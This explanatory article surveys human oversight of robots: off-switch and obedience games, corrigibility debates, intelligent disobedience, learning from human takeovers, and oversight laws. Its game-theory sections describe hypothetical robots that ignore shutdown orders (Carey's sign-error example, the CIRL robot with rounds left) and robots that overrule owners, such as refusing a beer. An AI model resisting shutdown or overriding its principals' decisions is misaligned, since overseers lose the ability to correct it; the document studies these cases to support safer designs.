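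Driver monitoring uses a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel to detect inattention and warn the driver. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, 14 people used Tesla's Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles over a month. They quickly learned to respond to the first reminder, so stronger warnings became much rarer after the first week. But the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder stopped. They had learned to stop the warnings without necessarily paying more attention to the road.

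After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. These changes address what went wrong, but the company did not run a controlled test, so nobody can say how much each one helped.

Some remedies change the robot instead of the person. Jiang and colleagues found that most people, and novices especially, preferred a robot that asks for help to one they have to watch for signs of trouble. When the robot asks, people don't have to notice the problem themselves, which complacency makes them worse at doing. However, the robot can ask for help only with mistakes it can detect, and if it detects most of them, the overseer still has to catch the rest, which are rare and unexpected.

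## When should a robot follow an order it judges to be wrong?

A robot that always obeys will sometimes do harm, because people sometimes give bad orders, but one that overrules people will make mistakes of its own, perhaps while somebody is trying to stop it. Researchers have used simple mathematical games to work out when a robot does better by deferring, or leaving the decision to a person.

### The off-switch game

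*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering one action. It can bypass human control and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. She does know, but she can't give the robot a full list of her preferences.

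Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to its human overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch anything when it is off. The robot in this game benefits from leaving the switch alone, because the person uses it only when the action would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, meaning she always makes the choice that is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot has any doubt about whether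 the action is good or bad, even when it is 99 percent sure.

Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring to her is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*.

| Her error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Defer |
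| 10% | 5 | 2 | Defer |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | Defer |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. This robot's best guess is to act, which is wrong 40 percent of the time. If it were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it should defer only if she were wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so offering him an off switch would be irresponsible.

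Asking also takes time. If the delay from each question subtracts 1 point, deferring is worth 5 − 10*e*, which is better than acting without asking only if she errs less than 30 percent of the time. If the delay subtracts more than 4 points, the robot should act without asking, even if she never errs.

Unequal stakes change the answer too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any stakes and for people who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Their analysis implies that, compared with acting, deferring gains the harm a person prevents and loses the good she blocks:

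gain from deferring = (chance the action is bad × chance she stops a bad action × average harm) − (chance the action is good × chance she stops a good action × average benefit)

Suppose a robot is 95 percent sure that an action is worth +10 points, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is worth −100. A person who can block the action misjudges it 10 percent of the time. On average, her decisions prevent 4.5 points of harm and block 0.95 points of good. The robot therefore does 3.55 points better by deferring to her than by acting on its own, even though she is wrong twice as often as it is.

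A designer might try to make a robot defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this works, but the robot then achieves less for its owner. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because the added uncertainty makes it worse at picking one to propose.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

In the off-switch game, the person only allows or blocks what the robot proposes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at every step but may do something else. They define its obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value it is expected to gain by using its own judgment instead of following every order.

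A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, and its results can be no better than its owner's judgment. Suppose an owner chooses between two routes for each delivery, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and she orders the better one 80 percent of the time.

| Robot | Average value | Autonomy advantage | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Always finds the better route | 10 | +2 | 80% |
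| Finds the better route 70% of the time | 7 | −1 | 62%, if its errors are unrelated to hers |

A robot could serve a person's preferences better than she does, even though it has to learn them from her orders, because her mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. The robot in Milli's model scores each action on several features, such as time, cost and noise, and estimates how much weight she gives to each. It assumes that she orders better actions more often than worse ones. The robot might learn, for example, that she cares much more about quiet than about speed, and then recognise a hasty order that doesn't fit those preferences.

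Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct, the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. They also proved that the best robot always obeys if and only if the person is rational. If she never makes mistakes, any set of weights that fits all her orders also makes her latest order the best action, so the robot follows it. If she does make mistakes, a robot that keeps learning will eventually find orders it can improve on.

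In a simulation, a robot with ten possible actions and ten features used whichever weights made the person's orders most likely. As it learned, its advantage rose to the maximum possible, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot eventually had more to gain from using its own judgment, but it learned more slowly because her orders were less informative. An owner's frequent mistakes are therefore a poor reason to let a new robot overrule people.

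### When the robot has the wrong model

Suppose a hospital robot's model includes time and battery use but not noise. At night, a nurse orders it to take the longer corridor so that it won't wake the patients. No weighting of time and battery use makes the longer corridor the better choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and takes the shorter one.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features also disobeyed more than they should have, and some would have done better by always obeying. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient by giving them more ways to make sense of an order, but these robots still reached the maximum advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

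They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it calculates. For each order, it checks whether a model based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing features and should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

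The test can miss errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot whose software can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. Whenever a person orders the good action, the robot records a correct prediction. It passes the test, stops obeying automatically, and takes the bad action from then on. If the good action were switching itself off, the robot would ignore every order to do so.

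Carey's main example is a programming error. In 10 percent of cases, the robot's formula for the person's preferences has a plus sign where it should have a minus. The error matters for half of the possible preferences, so 5 percent of the time the robot heads for an outcome that would lose the person 50 points. She orders it to shut down, but it ignores her because carrying on scores higher under its faulty formula. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points. Since the most she can gain in any other case is 2, she would be better off without the robot.

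If the robot instead has to shut down whenever she orders it to, she can earn 0.9 points on average. But a faulty robot may find a route on which nobody can give the order. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong. Carey also considers giving the robot the reward it would have earned by continuing, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button would make the robot avoid it. He concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. An emergency stop that cuts power to a robot's motors follows the same principle.

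Milli and colleagues similarly want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, because the robots' models of people will almost certainly be wrong. They hope robots will eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but warn that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Erring toward obedience seems right for most robots in service, because their designers can't list everything a nurse or a passenger might care about.

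### Misjudging the person

For the off-switch calculation, the robot also needs an estimate of how often the person is wrong, which varies with the person, the task and how tired she is. Suppose that in the first example she errs 10 percent of the time but the robot estimates 50 percent. It acts alone and earns 2 points instead of 5. If she errs 50 percent of the time and the robot estimates 10 percent, it defers and earns 1 point instead of 2. The robot loses 3 points by underestimating her and 1 by overestimating her, so with these stakes, a robot that is unsure which error rate is right should lean towards deferring.

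A robot that is very confident in its judgment has little to gain from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a digital assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely, so the assistant is 90 percent sure that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answers are never misleading. If they are misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. At any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough can do better by not asking.

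Neth also distinguishes between deferring to the user's answer and learning from it. If her answers were wrong 2 percent of the time, deferring would be worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding would be worth exactly 40, because the assistant would make the booking even if she said no. A robot that values information might therefore ask for permission and ignore the reply.

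One response is that an assistant with good reason to be so confident should go ahead. Neth agrees, provided the assistant's initial beliefs about the person's preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make robots safe without anyone specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people are fallible, a robot will keep its off switch only if its software accounts for its own uncertainty.

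The games also assume that the robot and the person want the same thing. A passenger who tells a robot taxi to drive along the pavement may be perfectly rational about reaching the airport on time. Under the theorem, the taxi should obey her, because the calculation includes only her interests. If engineers add the pedestrians' interests, she is no longer a perfect judge of what is best overall, and the taxi may have good reason to refuse.

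### When each knows something the other doesn't

A robot may do better if it sometimes doesn't defer to a person, even when that person is rational and wants the same thing. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of a software assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

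| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her system is old | +3 | −5 |
| Her system is new | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should say no, because running the code would lose her 1 point on average. A user with the new system should say yes. Always asking therefore earns 1 point on average. The assistant does best by running old-system code without asking and asking only about new-system code, which raises the average to 1.75 points. It then sometimes runs code that fails, but it no longer misses the cases where old-system code would have worked.

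Garber and colleagues proved that a robot can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows. A robot never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the optimal robot defer less. In the file example, the assistant could safely leave every decision to the user if it could tell her which code it had. In other cases, a channel that carries only part of what a robot knows can reduce deference. A remote human assistant who sees a robot's video but not its other sensor data falls between the two extremes.

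The person also has to decide whether a request deserves her attention. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a robot chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can change the action only if the robot asks and she oversees. If she trusts the robot, its action goes ahead even if it asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a similar game in which only the person knows her preferences and only the robot knows how good its proposal is likely to be.

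### Robots that keep learning

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, but a household robot makes thousands. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines what happens over 100 rounds. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off, and CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a family of games in which a robot learns what a person wants. Suppose a robot proposes an action worth −1, another action is worth +1, and the person tells the robot to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot expects to do more good by staying on and proposing something else, so it ignores the order.

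Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem. She can reject one proposal and keep the robot running, so a shutdown order then means that nothing the robot could do would help. A robot could also make her decisions easier by asking about one small action at a time, but then it might ask before picking up every mug. The disobedience in these examples may be fairly mild, because the robots that break the strict rules mostly pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected.

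Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a more serious objection, that a robot could refuse to shut down, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act on its final estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the robot's initial uncertainty has not made it any easier to stop. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays his argument and replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game.

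Russell replies that a robot could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the beginning. He adds that if its estimate were only 0.1 percent off, people would probably still do far better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He also expects that a robot using any rule people know how to write today for learning human values would end up far from the truth.

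The main disagreement is whether a robot's model could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. This can happen on a small scale: if the hospital robot has no measure of noise, it can't learn that a nurse cares about noise, however many orders she gives. That doesn't show that a much more capable machine's errors would be disastrous. A robot that can't reason about its own off switch also can't plan to avoid it, so Yudkowsky's objection matters less for a delivery robot than for the advanced systems he has in mind.

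*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making deference a goal in itself instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The robot has five goals: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. The goals' weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. This should help with errors in the task goal, but the robot would also have to defer to people who were wrong, and so give up some of the advantage that Milli and colleagues describe.

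### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to refuse an order to walk forward when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky argued in 2025 that robots should be capable of it too. She uses a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone. A guide robot for a blind person might apply it like this:

1. It has a standing goal, which is to keep the person safe.
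2. It works out her immediate goal, which is to reach the station.
3. It infers her plan, which is to turn left and cross the main road.
4. It checks the plan against both goals and finds that the crossing is closed for repairs.
5. It suggests another route, asks what she would prefer or, if necessary, refuses to go on.

The left turn itself is safe, so a robot that checked only one order at a time would take her most of the way to a crossing she can't use.

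*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the relationship between dog and handler as a formal game. The leader proposes each action, and the follower either obeys or leaves things as they are. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The follower gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action. The best follower refuses only harmful actions, and if a safe way to the goal exists, the pair will find it.

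If there is no safe way to reach the goal, the leader and follower may end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the follower prevents harm indefinitely but the leader never gets there. For example, a guide robot on a traffic island could refuse every order to step off it. The robot would prevent harm, but it would have no practical autonomy until somebody came to help.

The game assumes that the follower always recognises danger and that the surroundings don't change, which makes the case for disobedience look stronger than it is. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real robot might obey a harmful order by mistake. It might also refuse a safe one because its sensors register a shadow as a hole.

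A robot may refuse an order for reasons other than hazards. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot that can't make a sandwich because it has no ingredients, a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is due to clean it, and a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. A user can easily check whether there is any bread. The beer refusal is harder to assess because it depends on the robot's judgment about how the owner should live, and he may disagree. The paper calls for a chain of command through which the user can override a refusal. This would let the owner have his beer, but a guide robot's user might also override a warning about a car she can't see.

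Instead of refusing an order outright, a robot can sometimes achieve the order's purpose in another way. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software that changes its plan when a command would break one of its standing rules, but still tries to do what the user wanted. Similarly, a guide dog that refuses to cross a road can wait until the road is clear.

Mirsky's examples also include robots that go beyond refusing. A surgical robot might interrupt a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding, and a warehouse robot might break through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Such robots need much better judgment than one that merely stays where it is. People could also abuse them, for example by faking a fire to get the warehouse robot out. Mirsky wants research to start in settings where the robot and its users share the same goals, with clear limits on what the robot may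 do and with human designers keeping ultimate control.

### Orders to stop and orders to go

Many of these disagreements are easier to settle if a robot treats orders to stop differently from orders to go. Waymo's cars, for example, can reject advice, although one in Austin followed a wrong answer about a school bus.

Suppose a delivery robot at a kerb calculates a 30 percent chance that a car is coming. Its remote assistant, who gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, tells it to cross. Her answer lowers the chance of a car to about 2.2 percent. If crossing now saves a minute, worth 1 point, and a collision loses 1,000 points, the expected value of crossing is still about −21 points. The robot should wait or ask again, even though she is probably right. If she had told it to stop when it calculated that the road was clear, obeying would have lost it about a point.

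One possible rule is that a robot must always obey an order to stop but may refuse an order to go. This would satisfy most of Carey's concern about shutdown and still let robots disobey as guide dogs do. The rule needs exceptions because stopping can be dangerous. A robot halfway across a railway line should clear the track first, and a car shouldn't stop in a motorway lane because a toddler inside pressed a button. In such places, engineers could make "stop" mean going to the nearest safe place and stopping there. A robot can't do this if an emergency switch cuts its power, so whoever presses the switch has to judge whether the robot is in a safe place to stop.

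## Do interventions teach robots to need fewer of them?

If a robot's software learns from a correction, the person who gave it may not have to repeat it. In experiments from 2026, robots trained on human corrections completed many more attempts without help, at least on tasks they had practised. There is much less evidence that people then intervene less often in everyday service.

### Why good demonstrations are not enough

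The simplest way to teach a robot is to have a person steer it through a task many times, then train its software to copy the recorded movements. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakness of this method. If the gripper drifts slightly to one side of an object, it may reach a position that no demonstration covered. The software then has no good example to copy, and its next movement may take the gripper further away. Skilled demonstrators don't solve this problem, because they rarely make the mistakes the robot will have to recover from.

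Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the robot makes a mistake on 1 percent of them. If it can't recover from mistakes, it completes 37 percent of its attempts (0.99 to the 100th power). If it learns to recover from nine mistakes in ten, it completes about 90 percent, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

Corrections during the robot's own attempts supply the missing examples. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the software retrains on the old and new examples. A 2019 version, HG-DAgger, lets a person decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

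### From a takeover to new software

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, trained a two-armed robot on three jobs, one of which was to put a marker in a soft pencil pouch and zip it closed. They started with 200 demonstrations of each job and then repeated this loop:

1. The robot attempts the job 100 times.
2. In about half of the attempts that go wrong, an operator takes over and finishes the job. The rest end in failure.
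3. The software records the camera images, the movements, the result, and whether the robot or the operator was in control at each moment.
4. The software trains on the demonstrations and the new recordings, and the robot starts the next round with the updated version.

If several robots share the same software, a correction to one can help them all. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training one shared model on data from 16 robots, which included the robots' own attempts and occasional human interventions. The model reached an average success rate of 95 percent on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries.

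When a few people supervise many robots, they need a rule for which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared such rules using 100 robots and ten supervisors, all simulated. It measured "return on human effort", roughly the number of tasks the fleet completes divided by the time people spend helping. The paper's own rule sent help first to robots that were stuck, then to those whose software was most uncertain, and then to those most at risk of getting stuck. This rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives, though its advantage was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people.

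Early in training, supervisors following this rule left stuck robots idle, because freeing a robot gets it working again but teaches it nothing. They instead steered other robots, which produced examples to learn from. A company that followed the rule would get less work from its fleet at first but have better robots later.

People can also save time by demonstrating only the hard parts of a task. In Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues' *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), planning software handled the easy movements and handed control to a person for steps such as fitting one part into another. The system queued these handovers so that one person could serve several robots. Fifteen people tried it for ten minutes on each task. On a coffee-making task, they recorded an average of 28.7 demonstrations each, compared with 11.2 when they steered the robot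 throughout. Robots trained on ten minutes of one person's demonstrations succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when the person had steered throughout. Part of this gain came from the planner, which still did the easy movements after training.

### How much the robots improve

In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned from takeovers over three rounds. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), groups of robots learned five tasks, such as folding a shirt and packing a phone into its box. The table shows how often robots succeeded without help.

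| Source | Task | At the start | After learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Pencil pouch | 36% | 92% |
| Fang and colleagues | Bottle into paper bag | 44% | 88% |
| Fang and colleagues | Three items into snack bag | 12% | 38% |
| *ROVE* | Erasing a whiteboard | 45% | 80% |
| *ROVE* | Bread into toaster | 57% | 87% |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Average of five tasks | 36% | 81% |

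If every failed attempt needed one rescue, the fleet in the last row would have gone from 637 rescues per 1,000 attempts to 190. The figures for Fang's robot are its best results over several rounds, so they may slightly overstate its performance.

The fleet then improved further without anyone steering the robots. Whenever a robot failed, the software searched successful attempts by any robot for moments similar to the few seconds before the failure, then trained more heavily on what the successful robot did in those moments. Average success rose to 97.3 percent. Although the robots needed less teaching, people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, reset the scene and watched for danger.

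Corrections may have stopped helping because the human operators were no better at the tasks than the robots. Operators who did the same five tasks by remote control succeeded about 81 percent of the time on average, almost exactly the robots' rate after learning from corrections. Adding more robots to the correction stage also stopped helping on two tasks and lowered success on a third, perhaps because the operators couldn't watch and correct so many. Learning without corrections could also lower success, as it did on two tasks when only eight robots pooled their attempts.

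Few experiments report how often people intervened. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new training method with an established one, HIL-SERL, on five tasks. A person controlled 32.3 percent of the robot's steps with the new method and 47.1 percent with HIL-SERL. The final success rates were 82.5 and 58.0 percent, respectively. These figures compare two methods, not the same robot before and after training. Even with the new method, a person controlled nearly half the steps on the hardest task.

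The clearest before-and-after figures come from *UniIntervene++* (2026), in which software decides when a robot needs help and what kind. During training on a ring-moving task, the share of control given to the robot's learned software rose from 36 to 91 percent, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 percent. Across five tasks, human intervention came to only 0.77 percent, but the learned software still relied on other help, much of it from software that corrected the robot's path or ran a program written for the task.

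None of these experiments followed robots in commercial service. Waymo says its cars' requests per mile have fallen, but it doesn't publish the rates.

### The credit problem

Many of these robots use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a score for the result, and learns to favour those that lead to high scores. Takeovers make the score misleading. If a person rescues the object after a grasp slips and the task succeeds, software that counts the whole attempt as a success partly credits the slipping grasp.

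Suppose a robot tries a loose grasp 50 times and a firm grasp 50 times. The loose grasp slips slowly, so a person can often save it, but the firm grasp either holds or fails too suddenly for a person to intervene.

| | Loose grasp | Firm grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 20 | 35 |
| Succeeds after a rescue | 24 | 0 |
| Fails | 6 | 15 |
| Success rate counting rescues | 88% | 70% |
| Success rate without help | 40% | 70% |

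Software that counted rescues as successes would learn to prefer the loose grasp, and the robot would need more help. The software may also learn to avoid what the person did if the task fails despite a good rescue.

Fang and colleagues deal with this by dividing each attempt according to who was in control. If nobody took over, the result applies to the whole attempt. If somebody did, it applies only to what the robot did after the last takeover. Neither the slipping grasp nor the person's movements get credit for the success, but the robot can still learn to copy the person's movements. If the robot then carries the object to the right place by itself, that part counts as the robot's success.

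The software also gives some movements more weight than others when it trains on the successful parts:

weight = 1 + tanh((1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *E*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *V* is how much the movement improves that chance (on a logarithmic scale), and *E* is how much faster than expected it brings the robot towards finishing. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a careful second grasp makes success more likely (*V* = 1) but takes extra time (*E* = −0.5). If success was doubtful (*p* = 0.2), the weight is 1.60, and the robot learns strongly from the movement. If success was already likely (*p* = 0.9), the weight is 0.66, because the extra care mostly wasted time.

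After the same amount of training, this method reached success rates of 60, 78 and 22 percent on the three jobs, higher than any alternative Fang's team tried. Simply copying the takeovers along with the demonstrations made the robot worse than at the start on two of the three. But no test changed the credit rule alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from that rule and how much from the weighting.

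Other methods penalise what the robot did before a takeover. Liu's software estimates how far the task has progressed, looks for a point before the takeover where progress went backwards, and lowers the value of the movements there. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the last few steps before a takeover, the final step most heavily. When the person had good reason to step in, a penalty gives the robot more information than withholding credit, as Fang's method does. But if the person took over from a robot that was doing well, the penalty teaches it to avoid a good movement, while Fang's method only loses an example.

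### Better at recovering, worse at ordinary work

Training on takeovers can also make a robot worse at what it already does well. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected natural failures from a simulated robot arm. One operator took over from points near the start of each failure and spent 14 hours steering to record 2,400 successful recoveries. They trained one copy of the robot's software on 2,320 of these recoveries and gave another copy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. They tested both copies on failures that neither had trained on, and on ordinary attempts from the beginning.

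| Training | Recovers from a failure | Succeeds from an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Recoveries only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on recoveries taught the robot something that more demonstrations did not, improving recovery by 29.4 percentage points. But it also lowered success on ordinary attempts by 30 points, so a robot that always started from the beginning would have needed more rescues than before. Some of the loss occurred because the robot copied the operator's slow arm movements, and many attempts ran out of time. Mixing in demonstrations reduced the loss, but hardly helped under a stricter time limit. The experiment used one operator, one training run for each method and no real robot, so the size of the loss could be quite different elsewhere.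 A company that tested its robots only on the failures it had just corrected would miss the loss.

### One person and ten learning robots

Robots that practise also need people to put things back after each attempt. *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this work by pairing a hard task with its easier reverse. A robot arm tries to fit a disk over a rod, then takes it off, which resets the scene for the next attempt. The software also plays successful removals backwards to get examples of fitting the disk. A person steps in only when the reset fails.

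In the disk task, the operator spent 21 seconds on failed resets while the robot ran for 2,472 seconds. One robot therefore took up 0.85 percent of her time, and ten would take up 8.5 percent:

operator load = number of robots × intervention time ÷ running time = 10 × 21 ÷ 2,472 = 8.5%

| Task | Intervention time | Running time | Load from ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 21 s | 2,472 s | 8.5% |
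| Computer mouse | 45 s | 1,909 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 42 s | 1,365 s | 30.8% |
| Brush | 23 s | 1,030 s | 22.3% |

Qiao and colleagues estimated these loads from one robot at a time and did not run ten together. As with fan-out, an average is a poor guide to how long robots wait when several need help at once. If the robots fail independently, the chance that at least one of the other nine needs help at the same moment as a given robot is about 7 percent in the disk task and about 24 percent in the test-tube task.

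The 21 seconds probably also leave out the time spent noticing a stopped robot and walking to it. The automatic reset failed in 20 percent of disk cycles. If there were about 60 cycles, 12 would have failed, and 21 seconds would allow less than two seconds for each failure. Adding 15 seconds per failure for noticing and walking over would raise the load of running ten robots to about 81 percent.

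After training, the robot still fitted the disk in only 65 percent of trials, so the operator's low load doesn't mean that the robot had mastered its task. The operator had to respond only when the robot failed to reset the scene, not when it failed to fit the disk. A factory that needed every disk in place would require much more help. Most of the operator's work also came earlier, in the 16 minutes or so it took to record the 50 starting demonstrations.

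### What takeovers teach badly

How much a robot learns from a takeover depends on when and how the person steps in. In *ROVE*, operators controlled the humanoid with their own bodies and usually took over when it was already close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back while they adjusted to its posture. A robot trained to copy every takeover learned to hesitate too, and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations. The method that raised success to 80 and 87 percent treated the end of this adjustment phase as a failure, so the software assigned a higher value to the recovery that followed.

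If a person steps in too early, the recording may contain no mistake to correct. The novices who supervised a simulated robot in tunnels, for example, often interrupted it before it had a chance to free itself. A takeover also doesn't show why the person stepped in, though a spoken reason could help.

Rare failures give a robot few examples to learn from. If a delivery robot meets a certain kind of trouble once in 10,000 trips, its fleet has to make about a million trips to collect 100 examples. Examples also become scarcer as a robot improves. When its failure rate falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, 100 attempts produce two failures instead of 20. The remaining failures may also be the most varied, so a correction for one may not help with the next.

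New tasks can offset the drop in interventions that comes from learning. Suppose a fleet does 1,000 familiar jobs a week and succeeds at 97.3 percent of them, so people intervene 27 times. The company then adds 100 jobs a week of a new kind, and the robots complete only 36.3 percent of those. People now intervene about 64 more times a week, which more than triples the total, although the robots are no worse at the old jobs. A company that keeps adding new kinds of jobs may therefore never see its total number of interventions fall, even if each task needs less help over time.

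The count is also hard to interpret because a company can use the same takeover in three ways. When an operator takes control of a delivery robot at a kerb, the company can report the takeover as a prevented accident, train its software on the recording, and advertise greater autonomy if takeovers fall the next month. Each use may be legitimate, but they give the operator conflicting incentives. For safety, she should step in early, but waiting until the robot's mistake is clear may produce more useful training data. If the company publishes the number of takeovers, she may feel pressure not to step in at all.

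Fewer takeovers could mean either that the robot has improved or that its operators have become more tolerant. Recording the reason for each takeover would help to distinguish the two, as would regular tests in which people step in only to prevent harm and any attempt where they do counts as a failure.

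## What do laws on human oversight demand, and can people meet the demand?

The law can forbid a robot to act alone, so the robot may have to wait for help it no longer needs. Some laws require a person to supervise the robot or approve certain actions. Others let officials decide where and when it may operate. Either kind of law can reduce the robot's practical autonomy without changing the robot itself.

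| Rules | Who has the main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them | Agreed postponement to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| German road traffic law | The vehicle's manufacturer, its keeper and a "technical supervisor" | In force since 2021 |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Developers and licensed operators | Passed, but full operation planned for late 2027 |
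| California's rules for driverless cars | Manufacturers and their remote staff | Revised in April 2026, with some duties starting in July |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Weapon developers, commanders and operators | In force since 2012, with a major revision in 2023 |

### Europe and the Pentagon

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

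*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In the report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few technical specifications, so developers must work out suitable measures themselves. Private users have no duty of oversight.

A surgical robot could fall under these articles if an independent body has to assess its safety before sale. Driverless cars come under EU vehicle law instead, and military robots are exempt. The duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under that timetable,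 no robot maker has to comply with Article 14 yet. The negotiators also agreed to regulate AI in machinery, which includes most factory robots, mainly through the EU's machinery law.

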